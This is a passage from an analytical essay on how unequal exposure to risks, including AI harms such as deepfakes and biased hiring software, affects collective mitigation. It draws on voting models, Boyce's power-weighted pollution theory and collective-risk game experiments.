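Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts applies a related argument to the companies and governments that could reduce AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

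The panel rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable. It gave much of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and similar responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated companies that supply data and computing power as the least vulnerable, typically at 2 out of 5. From this, Saeri and colleagues infer that incentives are misaligned, because those most responsible for reducing the risks would not suffer most from them.

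But the ratings do not measure behaviour. The study did not compare what developers spend on risks that threaten them with what they spend on risks that mostly threaten others, which would be a more direct test. Its definition of responsibility also combines an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating doesn't mean that the actor is neglecting the problem. Saeri and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about responsibility to differences in values, which more data would not settle.

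Saeri and colleagues note that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to bridge the same gap in aviation and other industries. The gap therefore need not prevent mitigation, but they are concerned that comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

### When majorities protect minorities

One objection to the voting argument is that majorities often do pay to protect minorities. In 1972, for example, the United States Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, to most people with permanent kidney failure, whatever their age, even though very few voters had the disease or expected to get it.

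Medicare as a whole is weaker evidence. Morgan (2006) reports that both Medicare and Social Security, the public pension system, were enormously popular and kept their support even as opposition to taxes grew. But most voters hope to grow old, so their exposure is not small. Meanwhile, proposals to cover long-term care and people without insurance had failed, and their benefits were less certain for the average voter. Congress did expand coverage for uninsured people in 2010.

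Bargaining may lead majorities to help minorities. *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* models two politicians who compete for votes and can promise favours to particular people. In a symmetric equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy, each proposes the policy that creates the largest total benefit. In the unequal case, a politician could propose spending 9, funded by taxing the exposed person 5.4 and the others 0.4 each. The exposed person would bear 14.5 instead of 29.0, and each of the others 0.5 instead of 0.53, so all ten would vote for it. This doesn't work if the exposed person has only 2 to spend, unless they have something else to offer, such as their support on another issue.

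Voters may also care about other people. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, richer members who cared more about others, as measured by a separate task, contributed more to the public solution. In the example of the ten people, a little concern is enough to change the vote. If each of the nine cares about the exposed person's losses a tenth as much as about their own, they vote for 9, because each pays only a small part of the bill. In larger groups the concern needed is smaller, roughly one divided by the number of taxpayers.

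So the voting argument holds only if voters are almost completely selfish or unaware of the harm. With AI, lack of awareness may be the more common problem. Voters can easily picture a patient who will die without dialysis, but they are unlikely to hear about job applicants who don't know that software marked them down.

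## The case that it depends on who is exposed and whether harm spreads

The arguments that unequal exposure produces more action and that it produces less use the same ten people, but reach different conclusions because they differ in who decides how much the group spends. The person with an exposure of 91 decides when each person gives separately, and the other nine decide when the group votes. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between, since a small group with good lobbyists can win over a parliament and a much larger group may never get a hearing. Some researchers therefore think that inequality has no fixed effect, and that how much a group does about an unequal risk depends on how much say the exposed people have and how much of the harm reaches everyone else.

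### Power and pollution

*Inequality as a Cause of Environmental Degradation*, by the economist James Boyce (1994), develops a theory of this kind for environmental damage. It divides the people affected by a polluting activity into winners, who gain overall, and losers, who are worse off overall. Sometimes the winners can impose this harm because the losers have not been born yet or don't know what is making them ill. Boyce concentrates on losers who know about the harm but lack the power to stop it. In his example of an office where one person enjoys cigars and another hates smoke, the amount of smoking is likely to depend on which of them is the boss.

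Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses from pollution and recommends the amount with the largest total. Boyce thinks that real decisions follow a "power-weighted social decision rule", which multiplies each person's gain or loss by that person's power before adding. Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999), in *Power distribution, the environment, and public health*, write the rule as choosing the amount of pollution that maximises

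Σ p_i b_i,

where p_i is the power of person i and b_i is their net benefit from pollution. If everyone has the same power, the result is the same as in cost-benefit analysis. If the losers have no power, the winners pollute for as long as it pays them. A more recent example of a weight of zero comes from Boyce (2022), in *The Environmental Consequences of Inequality*. When the US Environmental Protection Agency analysed limits on power-plant emissions in 2017, it counted climate damage outside the United States as worth nothing.

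If pollution stops at the point where another ton would cost the losers four times what it would bring the winners, Boyce would conclude that the winners have four times as much power. He admits that this is circular, because it infers power from the outcome that power is supposed to explain. But he argues that the theory is still testable, because it predicts that the same people should come out ahead in one decision after another and should have more wealth or other signs of power.

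Wealth is only one source of power. Boyce also lists gender, ethnicity, class and group size, and he thinks the political system determines how much each counts. In the Soviet Union, power was unequal even though wealth was fairly equal, and people with little power bore most of the severe environmental harm. In *Is Inequality Bad for the Environment?* (2007), Boyce adds that besides winning decisions, powerful people can keep a question off the agenda, shape what other people want, or present them with a fait accompli. AI developers are well placed to do the last of these, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

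### Ten people with unequal influence

The example of the ten people can include power as well. Give each person an influence weight λ_i, their share of the say in the decision, so that the ten weights add up to 1. The ten still split the bill equally, but they now choose G to make the influence-weighted total of their costs as small as possible. That total is

G / 10 + (Σ λ_i d_i) / (1 + G),

and it is smallest when

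G = √(10 Σ λ_i d_i) − 1.

This is the formula for a single voter, with the voter's own exposure replaced by an average weighted by influence. In the uniform case, that average is 10 however influence is divided among the ten people, so they always spend 9. In the unequal case, spending depends on how much influence the person with an exposure of 91 has. The table assumes that the other nine share the remaining influence equally.

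| Influence weight of the exposed person | Influence-weighted exposure | Total spending | Spending plus remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.16 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 26.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 20.4 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 91 | 29.2 | 32.5 |

The top row matches the majority vote, in which the exposed person's vote doesn't affect the outcome. Giving them a hundredth of the influence raises spending by more than half, because they have much more at stake than anyone else. With a tenth, an equal share, the group spends the efficient amount. With half, it spends more than twice that, and the nine people who face little danger pay most of the bill.

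A second way to write the influence-weighted exposure separates the size of the risk from the question of who bears it:

Σ λ_i d_i = average exposure + n × cov(λ, d).

Here n is the number of people, and cov(λ, d) is the covariance of influence and exposure. The covariance is positive if influential people tend to be more exposed, negative if they tend to be less exposed, and zero if the two are unrelated. When the exposed person has a weight of 0.01, the covariance is −0.81, so the influence-weighted exposure is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. Unequal exposure raises spending above the uniform case when the covariance is positive and lowers it when the covariance is negative. Welfare state researchers have similarly asked whether the people most at risk of losing their jobs are also the poorest.

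For AI harms, the covariance could be positive or negative. It may be positive for deepfake pornography of politicians, since ministers and party leaders are more exposed than their junior colleagues. It is probably negative for software that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud, because few claimants have much say in how the government checks them.

### Does unequal power do more harm than good?

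Powerful people can also obtain too much protection. In Dhaka in 1975, Boyce saw the Bangladeshi government bulldoze shantytowns and move their residents to distant camps in what it called "beautification". He thought the poor probably lost more than the rich gained by no longer having to see the slums from their cars.

Boyce nevertheless expects unequal power to make environmental damage worse overall. Rich people tend to be powerful, and they gain most from polluting activities because they consume more and own more of the companies involved. Mistakes in their favour are also harder to undo. A society that protects a forest too strictly can cut some of it down later, but it can't bring back an extinct species.

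Boyce's other two reasons concern the cost of mistakes, and the example of the ten people illustrates both. He argues that too much damage costs society more than too little, because each additional unit of damage does more harm than the last. For the ten people, spending 5 too little costs the group as much as spending 10 too much. He also argues that mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out. Suppose the group faces two risks, and the exposed person has a weight of 0.01 in decisions about one and 0.5 in decisions about the other. Average spending is then 11.9 per risk, which looks generous, but the average total cost is 25.7 instead of 19.

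Scruggs (1998), in *Political and Economic-Inequality and the Environment*, formalised Boyce's argument and concluded that equality may or may not be necessary to minimise environmental damage. Under some plausible conditions, inequality could even reduce the damage. According to Scruggs, the outcome depends mainly on how preferences differ between groups and on their decision rules, and two comparisons of countries supported the view that inequality does not systematically explain environmental quality. The ten people fit this criticism well, since with the same exposures they spend 2.16 if they vote and 9 if everyone has equal influence.

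Inequality might help the environment in at least two ways. Poorer households tend to spend more of each extra dollar on goods that cause pollution, so moving income from rich to poor may increase emissions. Rich people may also want more environmental protection. Drupp, Kornek and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Inequality and the Environment*, report that in 397 survey-based studies, the amount people would pay for environmental improvements rose by about 0.8 percent with each 1 percent rise in income. They know of no clear evidence that rich people care less about the environment.

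Boyce and colleagues had already accepted that rich people probably want clean air at least as much as anyone else. But they pointed out that rich people can live in cleaner places and drink bottled water, and have more to lose if polluting activities stop. After Scruggs's paper appeared, Boyce (2003) still thought, in *Inequality and Environmental Protection*, that theory and most of the evidence pointed to a harmful effect of inequality. In 2007 he replied to the objection that inequality could work in both directions, saying that victims are sometimes more powerful than polluters but that this is much rarer than the reverse.

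The main test by Boyce and colleagues compared the 50 US states. They estimated how equally each state distributed power from voter turnout, the fairness of taxes, poor people's access to public health insurance and the share of adults who had finished high school. States with more equal power had stronger environmental policies, after allowing for manufacturing, urbanisation and population density. Each standard deviation of additional equality went with policies about 0.6 standard deviations stronger. States with stronger policies also had less pollution and other environmental stress. This comparison cannot show that equal power caused the stronger policies, because voters who favour active government may support both generous public health insurance and strict pollution rules, which alone could produce the same pattern.

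Later research has not settled the dispute. Berthe and Elie (2015), in *Mechanisms explaining the impact of economic inequality on environmental deterioration*, found no consensus in theory or evidence, and found that researchers' conclusions depend on their starting hypotheses. Drupp and colleagues describe studies linking inequality within countries to worse local air pollution, and others linking it to lower carbon emissions per person. In 2022, Boyce himself thought the evidence was strongest for harms with immediate, visible health effects, and less conclusive for widely spread harms such as climate change.

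Most of these studies measure inequality of income or power, so they test the formula only indirectly. If exposure is uniform and everyone pays the same tax, unequal influence does not change what the ten people spend. A direct test would also have to measure exposure and determine whether the people who bear the harm have influence.

### When harm spreads

The influence of the exposed people matters less if the harm spreads to others. Suppose spillover replaces half of each person's exposure with the group average of 10. The exposed person's exposure falls from 91 to 50.5 and everyone else's rises from 1 to 5.5, so the total is still 100. In a majority vote, the other nine now choose to spend √55 − 1 = 6.4 instead of 2.16, although they care no more about the exposed person than before. Even if spillover replaces only a tenth of each person's exposure, they vote for 3.4.

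If a share s of everyone's exposure spreads in this way, the influence-weighted exposure becomes

(1 − s) Σ λ_i d_i + 10s.

As s rises, spending moves towards 9 from whichever side it started. If the exposed person has half the influence and half of the exposure spreads, spending falls from 20.4 to 15.7, so spillover also reduces the waste that powerful victims can cause. But total voluntary giving falls from 8.54 to 6.1, because the exposed person has less reason to pay and the others still have too little reason to.

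In practice, spillover usually adds harm instead of only moving it around. Someone who passes on an infection is no less ill afterward. If exposure stays at 91 for the exposed person and rises to 5.5 for everyone else, the total is 140.5 and the efficient amount of spending is 10.9. The majority still votes for 6.4, so spillover narrows the gap between the vote and the efficient amount but doesn't close it.

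The calculation also assumes that the nine people know the harm will reach them. People can recognize this more easily with an infection than with many AI harms. A convincing fake video of one politician may lead voters to doubt genuine recordings of others, but those politicians may not connect their loss of credibility with the fake. Cloned voices that deceive mainly older customers could also affect younger ones if banks responded by delaying everyone's payments.

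Boyce's 2024 lecture *Inequality and the Environment* describes research on industrial air pollution in US cities that may show something similar. In cities where Black and Latino communities bear a larger share of the pollution, white residents also breathe dirtier air than they do in cities where exposure is more equal. The pollution may spread, or officials who tolerate it in one neighbourhood may be lax everywhere. Heavily industrial cities may also have more pollution and more segregation, in which case neither explanation would be needed.

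### When the best or the weakest effort counts

The argument so far has assumed that a unit of mitigation is worth the same whoever pays for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good need not be the sum of individual efforts. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest effort. If ten people each maintain a stretch of a flood bank, water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest effort. If ten laboratories search for an antidote to the same poison, doctors use the best antidote, and the other nine laboratories add nothing.

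These rules change the effect of unequal exposure. The table shows the level of protection when the ten people decide separately and nobody can tax anyone.

| Protection depends on | Efficient level | Uniform case | Unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | 9 | 2.16 | 8.54 |
| The best effort | 9 | 2.16, if somebody volunteers | 8.54 |
| The weakest effort | 2.16 | 2.16 at most | 0 |

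Under the best-shot rule, one person has to do everything. When all ten people are equally exposed, each would again rather wait for somebody else to volunteer, and if two do, one effort is wasted. Unequal exposure removes this confusion because everyone knows who has the most to lose.

Under the weakest-link rule, the efficient level is lower because all ten people must pay for each unit of protection. In the uniform case, each is willing to go up to 2.16 if the others do, so nobody is tempted to free ride, though they may still settle for less if they don't trust one another. In the unequal case, the nine people with an exposure of 1 have no reason to do anything, which makes the exposed person's effort useless on its own. The exposed person would do much better to pay for the whole flood bank. Raising all ten stretches to 2.02 would cost them 20.2 and reduce their total cost from 91 to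 50.3. They would need both the money and permission to work on other people's land.

A hospital is in this position if attackers can reach its records through its least careful software supplier, and so is a country that depends on its neighbours' controls on dangerous AI systems. The supplier may have little to lose, and the hospital can protect itself only by paying for better security or requiring it in the contract.

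Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. The example's uniform case fits this ranking, since the group can reach the efficient level under the weakest-link rule and falls far short of it under the best-shot rule. The unequal case reverses the ranking, and the group gets no protection under the weakest-link rule.

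### When nobody knows who will be hit

Unequal exposure divides people only if they know who is more exposed. If the ten people vote before drawing lots for the exposure of 91, they choose 9, as in the uniform case. Differences in influence don't change this result, because everyone has the same expected loss of 10.

People often know something about who is in danger without knowing exactly who will suffer. If the ten learn that the victim will be one of six people, those six each expect to lose 16, and as a majority they vote to spend 11.6. If they learn that the victim will be one of four, the other six know they are safe and vote to spend 2.16. So support for mitigation can persist, and even grow, as people learn more about who is at risk, but it collapses when a majority learns that it is safe. People who wrongly believe they are safe will vote the same way as people who are.

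The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this kind of ignorance about one's own future position the "veil of uncertainty" and thought it helps people agree on rules. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) formalizes the idea for countries that provide public goods voluntarily. Because it starts with identical countries, it is a better guide to how countries behind the veil might cooperate than to what happens when some of them learn they are in more danger.

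For AI, this suggests that the timing of a decision matters. While workers were still unsure whose jobs AI would take, most would have a reason to support generous help for those who lost theirs. That reason would weaken if it became clear that the losses would fall on a minority of occupations. Support for protection can also grow when people learn of a harm they had never heard of. For example, job applicants who learn that software marks them down for their age may begin to demand protection.

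### What the evidence must answer

Whether unequal exposure raises or lowers mitigation in practice depends on four questions. One is whether unequal losses alone change how well people cooperate when everybody has the same money and the same say. If they do, some of the effect must come from exposure itself, perhaps because people think it fair for those in most danger to pay more, or to pay less.

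Whether well-off people can escape the harm also matters. If they can, even a pollutant or an infection that spreads widely may not reach the people with the most influence, and the extra votes that spillover brings may not come from the people politicians listen to.

It also matters whether people will act against a harm that falls mainly on others. Among the ten people, even a little concern for the exposed person would change the majority's vote.

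The last question is whether the exposed people have influence. Researchers can assign influence in experiments, but outside the laboratory they have to judge it from signs such as who belongs to a union, who can afford a lawyer and whose complaints lead to changes in the law.

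## Laboratory experiments with unequal losses

Outside the laboratory, the people most exposed to a harm usually differ from everyone else in other ways, such as their wealth or health. An experimenter can give all the players the same money and the same say, and vary only what each stands to lose. Researchers have done this only a few times, mostly with a game that imitates climate negotiations, and their results conflict.

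### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment, six players each start with €40 and have ten rounds to collect €120 together. In every round, a player can pay in nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reaches the target, the players keep whatever they haven't paid in. If it falls short, they don't get their payments back and may lose the rest as well. Milinski's team set the chance of that loss at 10, 50 or 90 percent.

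| Chance of loss after failure | Group's expected loss if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | €24 | None |
| 50 percent | €120 | One in ten |
| 90 percent | €216 | Half |

Failure at 10 percent was sensible, since the players would have paid €120 to avoid an expected loss of €24. At 90 percent they would have been €96 better off on average by succeeding, but half of the groups still failed.

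The ten people in the earlier example gain a little from every unit they spend, but here a group that collects €118 is no safer than one that collects nothing. If nobody else is paying, a player has no reason to start, because one person's €40 can't reach the target. But if the others have paid enough that one player can make up the rest, even a selfish player should do so, as long as the missing amount is less than their own exposure. So whenever the players' exposures add up to more than the target, there is a way to divide the cost that leaves everyone better off, even if the exposures are unequal. It is hard for the players to settle on one such division because they can't talk to each other.

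For identical players, the obvious solution is that each pays half of their money. Players with unequal losses could split the cost equally or ask those who would lose more to pay more, and each side can sincerely believe that its preferred rule is the fair one. Most researchers therefore expected unequal groups to fail more often.

### Equal money, unequal losses

Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, found the opposite. They put 510 students from Kiel and Rostock into 85 groups of six, with the same total money and the same €120 target as in Milinski's game. A group that failed faced a two-thirds chance of a disaster. When all the players were identical, the disaster took 75 percent of whatever each had left. When losses were unequal, it took 90 percent from three players and 60 percent from the other three. Each player's exposure at the start was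 therefore €20 with equal losses, and €24 or €16 with unequal losses. In other groups, everyone faced the same loss rate, but three players had €48 and three had €32. Others combined the two inequalities, so that the poorer players also lost the larger share.

Reindl ran a similar comparison in Vienna with 168 students in groups of four. Each student received 4 tokens a round for ten rounds, on top of 40 tokens that they could not spend on the target. Each group needed to contribute 80 tokens to reach the target. If it fell short, every member of an equal group lost 30 tokens, while in the groups with unequal losses two members lost 40 and two lost 20. Other groups had unequal wealth, and in some of these the poor faced the larger losses.

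| Groups that reached the target | Waichman and colleagues | Reindl |
|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 8 of 21 (38%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Unequal losses | 14 of 21 (67%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Unequal wealth | 12 of 21 (57%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Both, with poorer players losing more | 13 of 22 (59%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Groups with unequal losses succeeded more often in Germany and less often in Austria, but the evidence for both differences is weaker than the percentages suggest. Waichman and colleagues call the German rise from 38 to 67 percent significant based on a chi-square test with a p-value of 0.06. If unequal losses made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a hundred. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few groups, gives a p-value of 0.12.

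Reindl's most striking result was that every group succeeded when poverty and danger went together. The published p-value for the comparison with identical players is 0.003, but that treats the 80 people in those groups as separate observations, when the four members of a group always succeed or fail together. Counted by group, the comparison is ten successes out of ten against eight out of ten, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.47. Even the widest gap in the experiment, between these groups and the ones with unequal losses alone, has a p-value of 0.09. The drop from 80 percent success with identical players to 64 percent with unequal losses alone, which bears directly on unequal exposure, has a p-value of 0.64.

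Adding the two experiments together, 21 of 32 groups with unequal losses reached the target, compared with 16 of 31 groups of identical players. These figures are compatible with unequal losses making success anything from about ten percentage points less likely to nearly forty points more likely. Reliably detecting a real rise from 50 to 65 percent would require about 170 groups of each kind, eight times as many as Waichman and colleagues had. The experiments therefore rule out little beyond a very large harmful effect of moderately unequal losses.

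### Stakes, pledges and sharing rules

The identical players also did much better in Vienna than in Germany, which the design of the games may explain. In the game by Waichman and colleagues, the exposures of a group's members add up to €120, exactly the target, so success removed the risk of loss but gained the players nothing on average. Reindl's groups needed only 80 tokens to succeed and were certain to lose 120 if they failed. Four out of five groups of identical players already succeeded in Vienna, so unequal losses had little room to raise the success rate there, but a lot in Germany.

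The games also defined the loss differently. Waichman's players lost a share of what they had left, so paying reduced their exposure. A player facing the 90 percent loss began with an exposure of €24, but after paying in €15 had €25 left and an exposure of €15. Such a player had less to gain from the group's success as the game went on. In Reindl's game, the loss was a fixed number of tokens, so a player with 40 at stake in the first round still had 40 at stake in the last.

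After the third and seventh rounds, Reindl's players also told each other how much they would pay in the remaining rounds. These pledges were not binding, but members of successful groups broadly kept them. Members of groups that failed gave less than they had pledged after the third round. Waichman's players saw what the others had paid but could not announce their plans. An article from the London School of Economics (LSE) reports a similar result from its author's experiments with unequal wealth, where inequality reduced a group's chances most when the players could not communicate.

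The most revealing difference was in how the groups divided the cost. Before telling players their roles, Reindl asked what each type should pay. In groups of identical players, 93 percent said everyone should pay the same. In groups with unequal losses, 66 percent said this and 16 percent thought the more vulnerable should pay more. Members of groups with unequal losses supported 2.1 different rules on average, compared with 1.3 among identical players.

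Once they knew their roles, the less vulnerable players gave less than an equal share and the more vulnerable gave more. Only one group in Reindl's unequal-loss treatment shared the cost equally. In three of the seven successful groups, the more vulnerable players paid a clearly larger share, and groups tended to fail when those players did not take the lead. This looks like a weak form of Olson's exploitation of the great by the small, in which the person with the most at stake contributes more than an equal share. Disagreement about fairness did not itself predict failure, as the correlation between the number of fairness rules a group's members supported and the group's success was close to zero.

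In the German experiment, by contrast, unequal losses had little effect on equal sharing. In the first round, exactly half of the players paid €2, the equal share, the same proportion as among identical players. Nobody paid €1.60 or €2.40, the amounts that would have matched their losses. Among the 14 groups that reached the target, the more exposed players paid 52 percent of the total on average. Eight groups shared the cost roughly equally, and five divided it roughly in proportion to the losses.

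Selfish players would not do this. A player with an exposure of €16 who pays an equal share of €20 spends more than they expect to save. Risk aversion could explain the choice, but Waichman and colleagues calculate that it would have to be extreme. More likely, many players thought an equal split was fair, since everyone had started with the same money and the losses were only a possibility.

### When poorer players stand to lose more

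Climate change threatens many poor countries more than rich ones, and some harms from AI may also fall mainly on poor people. When the poor face the greater risk in the collective-risk game, players have conflicting reasons for deciding who should pay more, because the rich can afford to and the poor have more to lose.

In an experiment by Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013), 87 percent of groups succeeded when all players were equal and 62 percent when only wealth was unequal, according to Waichman and colleagues. The success rate was considerably lower when the rich also faced a smaller risk than the poor, because rich players then gave a smaller proportion of their money. When the rich faced the greater risk, they gave more and groups did better. Under the influence-weighted formula, a group does more when the players with the most to spend also have the most to lose.

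Neither of the later experiments found such a collapse. In Reindl's experiment, the rich paid about as much when they were less vulnerable as when everybody's losses were the same, and 80 percent of the groups followed the rule that the rich pay more. Eighty percent of the players had called this rule fair before they knew their own roles. Reindl suggests that the rich found it harder to evade their duty because the poor were doubly disadvantaged, with less money and greater vulnerability. Players mostly agreed about who should pay when they had different amounts of money, but had disagreed when only their losses differed.

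The groups in the German experiment behaved similarly. In the successful groups, the richer players paid 60 percent of the total, equal to their share of the money, even though they had less reason to fear a disaster. Waichman and colleagues calculated that selfish players would contribute nothing in this treatment, because no division of the cost is worthwhile for both the rich and the poor. More than half of the groups still reached the target.

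The lack of pledges doesn't seem enough to explain the collapse in the 2013 experiment, because Waichman's players couldn't make pledges either. The 2013 players also faced different probabilities of losing everything, whereas players in the later experiments faced losses of different sizes. A rich player with a small chance of losing anything may find it easier to imagine escaping than one who is sure to suffer a small loss. Testing this would require an experiment that varied only the form of the loss.

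Experiments with unequal wealth alone have given equally mixed results. Waichman and colleagues report that in a game by Tavoni and colleagues, half of the equal groups and a fifth of the unequal ones reached the target, while Brown and Kroll found no harm from inequality and sometimes a benefit. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poorer players gave a larger proportion of their money than richer ones, a pattern that seems to recur. This made inequality worse, particularly in the groups that succeeded, so a group can avoid a disaster and still leave its poorest members relatively worse off.

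### Bargaining over the bill

In the collective-risk game, players decide separately, but countries and interest groups often negotiate. Mahajan, Kline and Tingley (2021), in *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining*, put 182 American students into pairs to bargain over how to split a cost of 100. When both players were equally placed, each started with 100. One player proposed a split, and the other could accept it or make a counter-offer, up to a limit of eight offers.

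Each refusal carried a 25 percent chance that the game would end without a deal, in which case each player might lose everything. In the equal version, each player's chance of this loss rose with each refusal, from 20 percent after the first to 90 percent after the eighth. In the unequal version, one player faced the same chances, while the other's rose only from 5 percent to 40 percent.

The pairs with unequal risk reached fewer agreements, and the odds that the second player would accept the opening offer were about half as high as for equal pairs. Mahajan and colleagues found that the less vulnerable players were, if anything, more generous, so the gap did not arise because they bargained hard. Players with more money, however, made less generous offers.

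This experiment is one of the two that Malthouse and colleagues counted as isolating unequal vulnerability, and it appears to support the view that unequal exposure produces less action. But the unequal pairs were also in less danger overall, so they had less reason to hurry. Their average chance of loss was 12.5 percent after the first refusal and 65 percent after the eighth, compared with 20 and 90 percent for equal pairs. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that a fully rational player whose opening offer is refused can still expect to keep about 83 in the less vulnerable role, but only 58 in an equal pair. Separating the effect of inequality from that of reduced danger would require another treatment in which both players faced the lower average risk.

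The students also settled much earlier than rational bargainers would have. In theory, equal players should refuse every offer before the fourth, but about half of the pairs had agreed by the third. People who fear disaster, or who want to be reasonable, may agree to protect one another sooner than purely self-interested people would.

### Bad luck and bad performance

How people come to be exposed may matter as much as how exposed they are. Malthouse and colleagues ran their game with 164 adults recruited online, in groups of four where two members were in more danger than the other two. In 21 groups, a lottery assigned the roles. In the other 20, players first spent five minutes adding up strings of numbers, and the two with the lowest scores became the vulnerable ones.

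Sixteen of the 21 lottery groups (76 percent) reached the target, compared with eight of the 20 groups (40 percent) whose roles depended on their scores. The statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the ones in the German and Austrian experiments, with a p-value of about 0.03 from Fisher's test on the groups. The lottery groups already contributed more in the first round, £3.02 on average compared with £2.43, and both the safer and the more vulnerable players gave more. Malthouse and colleagues had expected this, because people who are safe by luck have less reason to feel that they deserve it, and people whose low scores have put them in danger may resent being asked to help.

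The experiment had no groups with equal risk, so we can't tell from it whether inequality helped or hurt. But the safer players were surprisingly willing to pay. An equal share of the £24 target was £6 per player, and although their exposure was only £5, they paid £5.18 on average. The vulnerable players paid £5.54, a difference that chance could easily produce. These similar contributions are consistent with the equal sharing in Germany but not with Reindl's experiment, in which vulnerable players paid more.

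Malthouse and colleagues also asked the players what would be fair. Their answers averaged a little over £5.60 for the safer players and a little under £5.20 for the vulnerable ones. If two players of each type had contributed these amounts, the group would have raised about £21.70 and missed its target. Players also tended to suggest slightly smaller contributions for people in their own position than for the others, and even a small shortfall meant the group failed.

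If the effect of luck is real, it may matter for AI harms that people can blame on their victims. Someone who sends money to a caller with a cloned voice may get less sympathy than someone whose photograph a stranger has turned into pornography, even if their losses are similar. But a much larger experiment, the 34-country game described below, casts some doubt on the effect. Either a lottery or an arithmetic test decided who was rich, and which one was used made almost no difference to how people played. People may think about danger differently from money, as Malthouse and colleagues suggest, or the result from the 41 groups may be partly due to chance.

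### Simulated players

Simulations can leave out the ideas about fairness that human players bring into the laboratory. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022), Merhej, Melo and colleagues created 200 simulated players and repeatedly sorted them into groups of six. Each player paid either a tenth of its money or nothing, and a group met its target if at least three members paid. If the group failed, each member risked losing 70 percent of its remaining money. Half of the players faced a higher chance of this loss than the other half, for example 80 percent against 20 percent when the average risk was 50 percent.

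The players started with no strategy and chose an action more often if it had worked well before. They knew only their own choices and results. The wider the gap between the two risks, the fewer groups reached the target, even though the average risk stayed the same. High-risk players learned to contribute more often, but low-risk players cut back even more.

This supports the view that unequal exposure produces less action, and it shows that the effect can arise without a vote or a dispute about fairness. But the simulation differs from the experiments in several ways. For instance, real players could see how close their group was to the target and could give a little more to make up for someone else. This, along with a sense of fairness, may have kept low-risk students contributing when low-risk programs stopped.

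### Private protection in 34 countries

In all these games, the players could escape the danger only by acting together. Gross and colleagues had found that private solutions draw money away from shared ones, but they had studied only students in the Netherlands. Malthouse et al. tested whether this also happens elsewhere, among 7,504 people, nearly all students, in 34 countries.

Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units each and two poor players with 80 each. Over ten rounds, they could pay towards a shared solution that cost 160 and protected everybody, or a private one that cost 60 and protected only the buyer. Anybody who ended the game without protection lost everything. If the group paid only for the shared solution, it would keep 240 units in total. If everyone bought private protection instead, it would keep 160.

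If the players split the cost of the shared solution in proportion to their wealth, a rich player keeps 72 units, compared with 60 under private protection, and a poor player keeps 48, compared with 20. Choosing the certain safety of private protection therefore means giving up 12 units for a rich player and 28 for a poor one. Consistent with this, 62 percent of rich players and 32 percent of poor players bought private protection, and rich players did so more often in every country.

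The groups kept 86 units on average, well below 240 and below the 160 they would have kept if all of them had given up on cooperation at the start. Only 15 of the 1,876 groups achieved the best result. About 61 percent paid for the shared solution, but in four out of five of those groups, at least one player had also bought private protection and so had paid for safety twice. Groups in which three members bought private protection kept the least, about 54 units, because the fourth member was often left with nothing. Sixteen percent of the poor players ended the game unprotected, compared with 6 percent of the rich.

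Before playing, people said it would be fair for the rich to give about 43 percent of their money to the shared solution and for the poor to give 40 percent. In the game, the poor did give 40 percent, but the rich gave only 31 percent.

Every group in this game had the same mixture of rich and poor and the same chance to buy private protection, so the game can't show how much worse either condition made things. The smaller Dutch experiments provide that evidence, while the larger study shows that the pattern is not limited to one rich country. Success varied between countries, and groups were more likely to fund the shared solution where players gave more in the first round. Those early contributions may not have caused the success, because people who start generously may also be the kind who keep giving.

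Groups can sometimes avoid this trap by abolishing the private solution. Malthouse et al. describe another experiment in which groups were often willing to do this, which increased support for the shared solution and reduced inequality. In the shield example, this would mean the ten people agreeing not to buy shields before any of them has bought one.

### What students playing for small sums cannot show

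Exposure is much less unequal in the collective-risk games than in many real harms. The most exposed players stood to lose 1.5 to 2 times as much as the least exposed, while the ratio in the example of the ten people is 91 to 1. The target was also always more than any one player could pay, which ruled out Olson's case of one person who cares enough to pay for everything. A fairer test would include a player with a great deal to lose and enough money to reach the target alone.

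The players could not vote on a tax either. Among the ten people, unequal exposure raises spending when everyone gives separately and lowers it under majority rule. An experiment could easily test whether real groups show the same reversal by having some groups give voluntarily and binding others by a vote, with the same exposures in both. None of the collective-risk games described here made this comparison.

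These games also mostly leave out unequal influence. Everyone has an equal say and the same information, and nobody can hire a lobbyist or keep a question off the agenda. The bargaining experiment comes closest to including it, since the less vulnerable player always makes the first offer, which Mahajan and colleagues intended as a rough imitation of rich countries setting the agenda. The players also know the odds, the target and exactly who is in more danger. People who face a real harm seldom know all of this.

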